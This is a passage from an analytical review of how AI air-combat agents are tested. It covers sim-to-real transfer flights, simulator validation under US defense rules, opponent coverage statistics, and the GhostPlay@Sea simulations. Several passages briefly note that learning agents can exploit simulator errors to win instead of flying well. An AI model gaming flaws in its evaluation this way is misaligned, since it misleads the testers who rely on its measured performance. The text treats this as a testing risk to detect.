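| Policy | Escapes with short delay | Escapes with long delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn late | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Turn early | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Measure the delay, then choose | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

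Suppose only the first two policies are available. An agent that trains with only the short delay learns to turn late, and if the real delay is long, it escapes only 40 per cent of the time. An agent that trains with both delays learns to turn early. Compared with turning late, this lowers its escape rate by 15 percentage points if the real delay is short, but raises it by 40 points if the delay is long.

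The third policy needs memory because it measures how quickly the jet responds to its first few commands and sets its timing accordingly. Have Remy's engineers seem to have wanted something close to this. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said that the agents "must learn to adapt", in the hope that the real dynamics would lie somewhere among the variations they had trained on.

That hope depends on how wide the ranges are. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real aircraft, while ranges that are too wide may lead the agent to learn an overly cautious policy because it has to handle unrealistic aircraft. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that starts from measured values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at its limits. The survey also warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to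 untested ones.

Randomization also varies only what the designer thought to include. If no version of the simulator has decoys or jamming, the agent will never encounter them in simulation, no matter how widely drag is varied.

### The verdict on Have Remy

The participants agreed that their method had enabled the agents to move from simulation to flight. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents evaded, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" across more than 100 test points.

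These judgements come from the people who built and flew the agents. Lockheed Martin mentions algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance, so measurements presumably exist, but neither the company nor the school appears to have published any. The Aviationist also says it is unclear whether the agents were trained further between flights. If they were, success on a later flight is weaker evidence for the original training method than success on the first, because it may partly result from the corrections.

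Robotics researchers regularly publish the kind of data that is missing here. *F4R* (2026) compares success rates in simulation and on a real robot for 24 policies, covering eight tasks and three amounts of training data. The correlation was fairly high, at 0.76. Yet one policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 80 per cent of real trials and only 20 per cent of simulated ones, a gap readers would not have seen if the paper had said only that the policies transferred well.

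Have Remy could support an even more precise comparison because its missile was a computer model both on the ground and in the air. Engineers could fly the same missile model from the same starting position against the jet's simulated and real paths. Any difference in miss distance would come from the aircraft and its surroundings, such as the wind or a delay in the controls. Lockheed Martin reports that its engineers could recreate in simulation the behaviour they had seen in flight, which is a step towards this comparison. But a model that reproduces a flight after engineers have seen it may still not predict later flights accurately.

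### F-16s that have to use their own sensors

DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme (AIR) focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where much of the difficulty is finding the enemy. Its test aircraft are ordinary F-16s fitted with a package called VENOM, which lets an agent use the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can switch between human and AI control.

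Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that everything worked, and that an agent took control the following month. DARPA (2026) announced the agent's flight on 16 July. A test pilot took off, handed control to the software and later took it back to land. The flight shows that the connection between agent and jet works, but it shows very little about tactics because the announcement gives no combat task or score.

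Valpiani, who by then managed AIR, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information and dealt with simulations rather than live sensors. The opponent in September 2023 was a real F-16, so for those fights he must have meant how the agent learned its position. Agents in the VENOM jets will have to work with the operational fleet's sensors and communications, and with the same gaps in their knowledge as a human pilot.

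He also said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. An experiment from a few months earlier is a partial exception. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, an agent on the X-62A steered towards an airborne target using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away. Flying to an intercept position is also much easier than fighting.

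*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries as things the X-62A lacked. HAVE HEAT later addressed the lack of real sensors.

AIR plans to make its tests gradually harder, as instructors do with new pilots. The agents will start with dogfights, then fight one against one at growing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. A new pilot may need one or two years to become proficient at that last stage. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare. Their missiles will remain simulated, as they are when human pilots train. DARPA then intends to transfer the agents again, to an uncrewed aircraft that handles differently.

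As of early December 2026, neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have announced a later VENOM flight or any results. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

### Real motion, simplified sensing

The agent's own aircraft was real in all of these flights. The rest varied:

| Flights | Opponent or threat | Agent's information about it | Weapons |
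|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Perfect | Simulated |
| ACE, September 2023 | Real F-16 with a pilot | Perfect | Simulated |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Supplied by the simulation | Simulated |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Real T-38 | Live infrared sensor | None reported |
| AIR, planned | Other aircraft, in growing numbers | The jet's own sensors | Simulated |

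A live flight can therefore have real motion but sensing and threats as simplified as those in a basic simulator. A report that a system was "tested in flight" should list which features were realistic, just as it should for a system "tested in a high-fidelity simulator". *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides transfer into perception, planning and control. The ACE flights tested control thoroughly, planning partly and perception hardly at all.

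Flights that mix real and simulated parts are useful if testers choose deliberately which parts are real. For example, an agent might win 90 per cent of its fights in simulation, 86 per cent in a real jet against a simulated opponent, 80 per cent against a real opponent whose position it is given, and 55 per cent when it has to rely on its own sensors. Because each step makes one more part of the fight real, the tester can see that sensing causes most of the drop. The *Physical AI* survey similarly recommends that robotics researchers report errors in observation, dynamics and actuation separately.

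There are too few flights to measure all of these steps, however. By the formula for comparing two win rates, distinguishing win rates of 80 and 55 per cent takes about 50 fights under each condition. HAVE HEAT completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, and at that rate 50 fights would take about 15 flights. Distinguishing 90 from 86 per cent takes about 1,030 fights, or about 305 flights, under each condition. Testers can get more information from each flight by comparing continuous measurements, such as the jet's path, instead of wins and losses. They will still depend on simulators for small differences and rare events.

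### Better simulators or more tolerant agents

If agents keep running into differences between simulation and flight, designers can improve the simulator or train agents to cope with a poor one. One argument for improving the simulator is that agents keep more of what they have learned if it represents aircraft, sensors and weapons realistically. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* states this premise in its introduction without a measurement to support it.

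DARPA's TIAMAT programme started from the opposite view. Noorani and colleagues, who describe the programme, argue that more fidelity alone is not enough, though they do not deny that better simulators have helped. They say that even the best simulators miss much of the real world, and that training in them takes too long to fit into the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle. An agent that trains in one detailed simulator may also overfit to that simulator's physics. DARPA adds that it is often impossible to model precisely how an adversary will act.

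Noorani and colleagues are also dissatisfied with domain randomization and similar methods, which they say typically assume a small gap between simulation and reality. TIAMAT's hypothesis is that agents will adapt faster if they learn from many different low-fidelity simulators and a limited amount of high-fidelity simulation, and if the simulators share what the programme calls semantic anchors, which are concepts that keep their meaning when appearances change. For example, doors look different from one building to the next, but all of them give access. In combat, the rules of engagement could be an anchor. DARPA (2023) suggested that this approach might cut transfer time from weeks or months to less than a day.

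Some evidence suggests that lower fidelity can help. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) cites a study by Truong and colleagues in which robots learned to navigate using camera images. The robots' training transferred better to the real world when the simulator moved them along their commanded path than when it computed the forces on them. The advantage was greatest when training time was short. This suggests that part of the benefit came from the extra practice a faster simulator allows, though the result also fits the idea that agents can overfit to the details of simulated physics.

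A fighter in a slow scissors fight depends on its exact dynamics, whereas a robot rolling through a building rarely does. In Persing's study, the point-mass model gave the cheap version of the aircraft a large and false advantage in such a fight. Practising for longer in that model would only have taught an agent to rely on the error. Using several simple simulators might protect against this if their errors differ, but if all of them let the aircraft fly too slowly, the agent will still learn that it can.

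TIAMAT's own tests use ground robots rather than combat aircraft. In one competition, a four-legged robot has to find things in unfamiliar surroundings. In the first phase, held entirely in simulation, teams get an hour in a new environment before receiving their task. In the second, they get eight hours of practice on real terrain. The other competition uses autonomous racing cars. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Solicits Proposals for Creating Improved Autonomy Transfer Techniques* gives the original schedule as two 18-month phases, with the number of teams cut from six to three between them. Noorani and colleagues later counted 14 teams.

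DARPA does not appear to have published results for the programme as a whole. Individual funded teams have published papers, including one by Liu and colleagues on their control variate method and *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), which is about robots that a person and a program control together. These papers do not test whether many poor simulators beat one good one. That would require training agents both ways for the same computing time and comparing them on the same real machine.

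*Physical AI* (2026), a second survey, describes how the two remedies work together in practice: engineers find where the simulator and reality disagree, correct the simulator with measurements, train a policy that tolerates the remaining error, and check it on the physical system. It reports that walking policies trained in simulators with randomized dynamics and motor models learned from data now routinely work on real robots without further training. Where vision or contact with objects matters, transfer usually requires some real-world data. If aircraft are similar, sensors will probably cause more trouble than flight dynamics, and the early X-62A flights, which had perfect information, would have tested the easier part of the transfer.

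Have Remy combined randomized simple simulators with a detailed one. Whether to correct a simulator or randomize it depends on whether engineers can measure the error. They can measure the delay in a jet's controls and correct the simulator to match, but for a secret enemy missile they have to train the agent on a range of possible missiles.

### Models that state their own uncertainty

AIR takes a third approach, which is to represent uncertainty in the model itself. According to DARPA, one of the programme's two technical aims is to create fast and accurate models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data". This uncertainty covers the agent's knowledge of its own side and the enemy, as well as the effects of deception.

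An ordinary model might predict that a missile will reach a target from 40 kilometres. A planning agent that trusts this figure treats shots from 39 and 32 kilometres as equally sure to arrive. Suppose the model instead gives the reach as 40 kilometres with a standard deviation of 5 and normally distributed errors. The shot from 39 kilometres has only a 58 per cent chance of reaching the target, while the one from 32 has a 95 per cent chance. The agent can then weigh the better odds against the danger of flying closer.

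If test data later reduce the standard deviation to 2 kilometres, the agent can fire from 37 kilometres with a 93 per cent chance. Testers can also use the model to plan their few flights for the conditions where its predictions are least certain.

In domain randomization, the designer sets the parameter ranges before training, and the policy learns to handle variation within them. A model that quantifies its uncertainty can update its estimates as data arrive, and a planning agent can use the new estimates without retraining.

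The approach fails if the model's predictions are wrong but its stated uncertainty is low. Testers can check for this by counting how many of the predictions given a 90 per cent chance came true. If only 60 per cent did, the stated uncertainty is too small. The check is reliable only for the kinds of situations it covers, and an enemy who uses deception will try to create ones that are not in the data. DARPA does not appear to have published such a check for AIR's models.

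## Validating the simulator and letting others repeat the test

Because flight tests cannot replace simulators, someone has to decide which simulators to trust. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that applies across the department, splits the decision into three steps:

- Verification checks that the program matches its developer's description and specifications.
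- Validation determines how accurately the program represents the real world for a specific intended use.
- Accreditation is the official certification that the program is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Suppose the specification for a simulated missile gives its drag. Verification would catch a typing error that doubled the drag in the code. Validation would compare the missile's simulated path with recorded firings, and might show that the specification itself was wrong. Even then, an authority could accredit the simulator for choosing between two radars if drag hardly affects that choice, but refuse to accredit it for choosing between two ways of dodging the missile.

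The instruction requires verification and validation throughout a simulator's life. The practice STAT COE described in 2022, in which a single approval was permanent, would not meet this requirement.

### Validated for what?

Under the instruction, a statement of intended use covers the problem to solve, how the user will apply the simulator, and the kind of output. All three change when a simulator built to compare aircraft is used to test an agent.

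| | Comparing two fighters | Testing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which aircraft to buy | Whether to let the agent fight |
| Application | Pilots or scripts fly standard manoeuvres | The agent chooses its own manoeuvres in thousands of random fights |
| Output | Turn rates, climb rates | Win rates, losses |

Accreditation for the first use therefore does not extend to the second, even if the program is unchanged. Engineers may have checked the flight model only at the speeds and angles used in standard manoeuvres, and an agent that learns to exploit errors may go outside that range.

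A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires validation plans to list the conditions that testers will vary. Plans must also describe any conditions that could matter but will stay fixed, because a simulator may be valid under some conditions and not others.

In an invented example, an agent wins 700 of 1,000 simulated fights. It wins 390 of the 600 fights in which both aircraft stay within conditions that engineers have checked, and 310 of the 400 in which at least one aircraft leaves them. If the simulator is accurate inside the checked conditions and worthless outside them, the real win rate could be anywhere from 39 per cent (the agent loses all 400) to 79 per cent (it wins them all). Readers could not work out this range from a report of "70 per cent in a validated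 simulator". The testers should also be suspicious that the agent wins more often outside the checked conditions (78 per cent) than inside them (65 per cent).

Official procedures for learned agents are incomplete. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, the method that produced the AlphaDogfight agents, and leaves this for a future update. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machine learning in general but offers advice rather than rules. One of the main difficulties it lists is AI components with hidden workings, which lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

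### Comparing the simulator with trials

The most direct check is to recreate real trials in the simulator and compare the results. The manual on simulation in operational tests calls for trials under the same conditions as the simulated runs, covering as much of the planned range of conditions as possible. Engineers must not validate a simulator with data they used to build or adjust it, so if they correct it after one flight, they need another flight to validate the correction.

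The accreditation plan has to state at the outset how much error is acceptable. Without a limit, a small trial can make a poor simulator look good. Suppose the plan requires the simulated time for an escape turn to be within 2 seconds of the real time on average. Over eight flights, the simulator's times are 1 second too short on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The 95 per cent interval for the average error runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 seconds. A tester who looks only for a significant difference will find none, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes errors of more than 2 seconds, so the trial has not shown that the simulator meets the requirement.

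If 32 flights give the same average and spread, the interval narrows to 0.3–1.7 seconds. The difference is now statistically significant, but the simulator passes because the whole interval is within the limit.

When trials of a whole fight are impractical, engineers can validate the parts separately, some of them in a laboratory. They also have to check the connections between the parts. A radar model and a missile model may each match laboratory data, but the simulated missile will miss too often if it needs ten new target positions a second and the radar model provides only one a second.

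### Asking pilots whether it looks right

In face validation, experts watch a simulation and judge whether its behaviour is plausible. In *Beyond visual range air combat simulations*, Kuroswiski, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) applied this method in Brazil to an agent-based model, in which each simulated aircraft follows its own decision rules and the outcome emerges from their interaction. Real pilots helped examine engagements between equal and unequal sides. The study also looked at aircraft fighting in pairs and the effect of outnumbering the enemy.

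Some behaviours reduced the advantage of superior weapons. Coordination between aircraft also significantly affected the outcomes and the validity of the simulation. The researchers conclude that the exercise confirmed that their results were plausible and made the simulations more credible. They present face validation as a phase that strengthens later validation steps.

The finding about weapons matters even to testers interested only in hardware. If tactics can offset a better missile, the result of comparing two missiles depends on the decision rules of the aircraft carrying them, and validating the missiles' flight paths is not enough.

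Plausibility is also a weaker standard than accuracy. Pilots can spot an enemy flying into a missile that any competent pilot would avoid, but they are unlikely to notice that the missile's range is 10 per cent too long. Asking every pilot the same questions makes their judgements easier to compare. In Toubman's study, weapons instructors answered the same nine questions about opponents whose behaviour was machine-learned and opponents whose behaviour was written by professionals.

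Face validation suits opponents better than the agent under test. An opponent that represents a human pilot should fly like one, so strange behaviour is a fault. Strange behaviour by the agent may be a good tactic that pilots have not thought of, or it may exploit an error in the simulator. Testers can look first at the behaviour that surprises pilots, but they need trial data or a better model to tell which it is.

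### Why opponents are harder to validate than aircraft

Engineers can sometimes extend a flight model beyond the conditions they measured because the same physical laws apply, but no comparable law predicts an enemy's tactics. The Department of Defense manual allows extending a flight model this way if engineers understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty.

Data on enemies are also scarce. Enemy pilots do not take part in trials, and the manual lists the lack of real threats as one reason to use simulation. Testers therefore have the least evidence for checking simulated opponents in the cases where they depend on them most.

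The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a US military simulator represents foreign forces accurately. Even if its analysts know an enemy missile's range and an air force's doctrine, enemy pilots who keep losing to an agent will change tactics, and the validated simulation of them will then be out of date.

Where live data are missing, the manual suggests substitutes including expert review, comparison with a more detailed model and sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis works for tactics as well as for thrust or drag. Suppose an agent wins 70 per cent of its fights when the enemy fires from 40 kilometres, 68 per cent when it fires from 50, and 35 per cent when it fires from 60. The tester still does not know what a real enemy would do, but can see that firing distance matters mainly between 50 and 60 kilometres and ask intelligence analysts about that interval. If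 the analysts cannot help, the lack of data may be a reason to refuse accreditation.

### What a win against one opponent supports

The Tactical Battle Manager won 165 of its 200 runs against a scripted opponent, which is good evidence that it usually beats that script from similar starting positions in the same version of AFSIM. However, these runs cover only one opponent, so adding more against the same script would not strengthen the evidence about opponents in general.

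Suppose an agent faces k opponents chosen at random from all those it might meet, and proves better than every one of them. Testers can then be 95 per cent confident that the share of opponents who are better than the agent is below

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Opponents beaten | Upper limit on the share that could beat the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the test opponents can't be a random sample of future enemies. Ten opponent scripts written by the same former pilots, for example, may all have the same blind spot.

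Testers can get more from a small number of opponents by keeping some of them secret. For the kinds of AI it covers, the Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that developers never see and that includes cases unlike the training data. For a combat agent, the equivalent would be a set of unfamiliar opponents.

A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent soon finds a winning tactic, a real enemy might find it too. If the opponent fails, that is better evidence of the agent's strength than a win over a scripted opponent, but the opponent may have had too little training. The report should say how long the opponent trained.

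### Five thousand runs with an adaptive enemy

Monroy (2026) reports in *First test* that the partners in the German project GhostPlay@Sea ran more than 5,000 simulations of uncrewed surface vessels, reconnaissance drones and attack drones working with crewed systems. They varied the equipment and weapons between scenarios, and the AI-controlled enemy could adapt its behaviour and develop its own tactics. The AI company 21strategies presented the results in Berlin on 5 November 2026 with Helmut Schmidt University and several arms companies, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026).

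Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that the results depended less on the number or quality of individual platforms than on how well their capabilities worked together. Tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. The project partners also say that the AI devised complex swarm tactics by itself. It learned to destroy armed speedboats first, because they were the greatest danger, and stopped using weapons that had proved ineffective.

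An agent cannot easily memorise how to beat an adaptive enemy, but if both sides learn in the same simulator, both can come to rely on the same error in it. For example, if simulated speedboats are easier to detect than real ones, attacking them first may work less well at sea than in the simulator.

It is also hard to judge how widely the main finding applies. How important each factor appears depends on how much the researchers varied it. If fleets range from 10 to 12 vessels while coordination ranges from none to perfect, coordination will almost certainly seem to matter more. The number of runs does not resolve this either. Spread evenly over 50 combinations of fleet and scenario, 5,000 runs would give only 100 for each, so a 60 per cent win rate would be uncertain by almost 10 points either way. Monroy gives no win rates and does not list the simulator's simplifications.

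The language models may have lost partly because they had less training in the simulator than the specialised agents, which would put them at a disadvantage whatever their general ability. A fairer comparison would also test both in a second simulator that was new to them.

The developers make strong claims for GhostPlay's realism. TDHJ's *Are You REDy?* describes an "ultra-realistic, high-fidelity environment" that models sensors, weapons, weather, vegetation, terrain and buildings. In *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal call it high-resolution and hyperrealistic. These descriptions list features but include no measure of their accuracy. Monroy reports that a first test has taken place off Denmark, but it is unclear which technology the partners tested, so the test cannot yet count as validation. Data from the war in Ukraine could help check the simulated enemy, but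 Monroy found no sign that any had reached Germany.

One consortium supplied both the agents and much of the simulation used to test them. According to Janes, Hensoldt contributed sensor models, Borchert Consulting & Research developed scenarios, and 21strategies wrote the decision-making software. This is a sensible way to build a prototype, but independent testers would make the results more credible, especially because some of the partners sell drones.

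According to Monroy's summary, *Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025), an earlier report from the project, found that purely defensive tactics often failed and that an early, coordinated attack drastically raised the success rate. In a review also titled *Thinking Before Sinking*, Livsey (2025), an outside reader, welcomed a team that was actually trying to make AI work in combat, but thought that the results "may be slightly more equivocal than they think". An outsider with the simulator could also have changed the enemy's weapons or tactics to see whether attacking early still raised the success rate.

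### Restricted and open simulators

Outsiders can seldom repeat tests run on military simulators. *B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024) lists several simulators that outsiders cannot freely use, including AFSIM, Saab's TACSI, the Brazilian Air Force's ASA and WUKONG. The US Navy's NGTS has a further drawback for research on learning agents, because it was built to train people in real time and running many copies at once is difficult.

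Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies of learned air combat and flight control, and mark only six as having open code. Six of the 16 closed studies used JSBSim, which is open, but kept the programs around it private, so an open component does not guarantee access to the rest. ASA also builds on open software, using models from MIXR, a framework from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Open simulators tend to leave out more of what decides a long-range fight. In the survey's table, nine of the 16 closed studies modelled radar in some form, compared with two of the six open ones, both of which used B-ACE. One obstacle is that the performance of military radars and other sensors is typically secret, as Pierron and Lahire point out.

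Unlike BVR Gym, B-ACE can hide enemy aircraft from the agent, but it simplifies flight much more. Its aircraft use no fuel and always fly at maximum thrust. Agents choose a heading, an altitude and how hard to turn, and the program assumes the aircraft can comply. Agents always have complete information about their allies. The developers accept that B-ACE is "not overly realistic" and intend it for early research, because restricted simulators contain much of the military's doctrine and secret knowledge.

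A successful repeat in an open simulator shows that the original researchers reported their result correctly, but not that the simulator is accurate. The greater benefit of access is that critics can change the test by adding a new opponent or radar noise, or search for a loophole.

A developer with a restricted simulator could let others repeat part of its test by running the same agents in an open simulator as well. If agent A beats agent B in both, outsiders can at least examine the results from the open one. If the order changes, the developer can add the features the open simulator lacks, one at a time, to find out why.

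Within government, independent teams can check a restricted test directly. The Department of Defense manual directs programmes to write contracts that give the government access to contractors' simulators, results and validation reports. It also requires protection for any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit. This limit on openness is reasonable because an opponent could use a full list of the fights an agent loses.

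### What a test report should state

The Pentagon's instruction requires documentation to include at least the simulator's version, intended use and acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results, the known limitations and the accreditation decision. The documentation must also state who carried out the checks and when. A report on an agent needs all this and a description of the test itself. The table gives an invented example.

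| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agent A wins more long-range missile fights than agent B |
| Features modelled | Six-degree-of-freedom flight, missile guidance, radar range and cone |
| Features left out | Jamming, weather, datalink delays |
| What the agents could see | Noisy tracks from their own radar; exact positions of teammates |
| Time to decide | Simulator kept running while the agents computed |
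| Opponents | Three scripts, one of them unknown to the developers, and one opponent trained for a week to beat agent A |
| Starting positions and seeds | 1,500 pairs, the same for both agents; full list attached |
| Runs | 1,500 per agent against each opponent; 12 of A's and 3 of B's discarded because of simulator faults |
| Results | Win rate and 95 per cent interval against each opponent |
| Validated use | Missile evasion at angles of attack below 25 degrees, from 32 flights; opponents' tactics reviewed by pilots only |
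| Fights outside validated conditions | 9 per cent of A's, 4 per cent of B's |

Results should be reported separately for each opponent. If agent A wins 95 per cent of its fights against the three scripted opponents and 20 per cent against the trained one, its average of 76 per cent does not match its win rate against any of them. The seeds let another team replay a particular loss if the team has the same version of the simulator and the program produces the same run each time from the same seed.

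A developer can publish most of this table even when some details must stay secret. It can withhold a missile's range and still disclose that the simulator had no jamming, that the agent knew its teammates' exact positions, or that all 200 wins came against one script.
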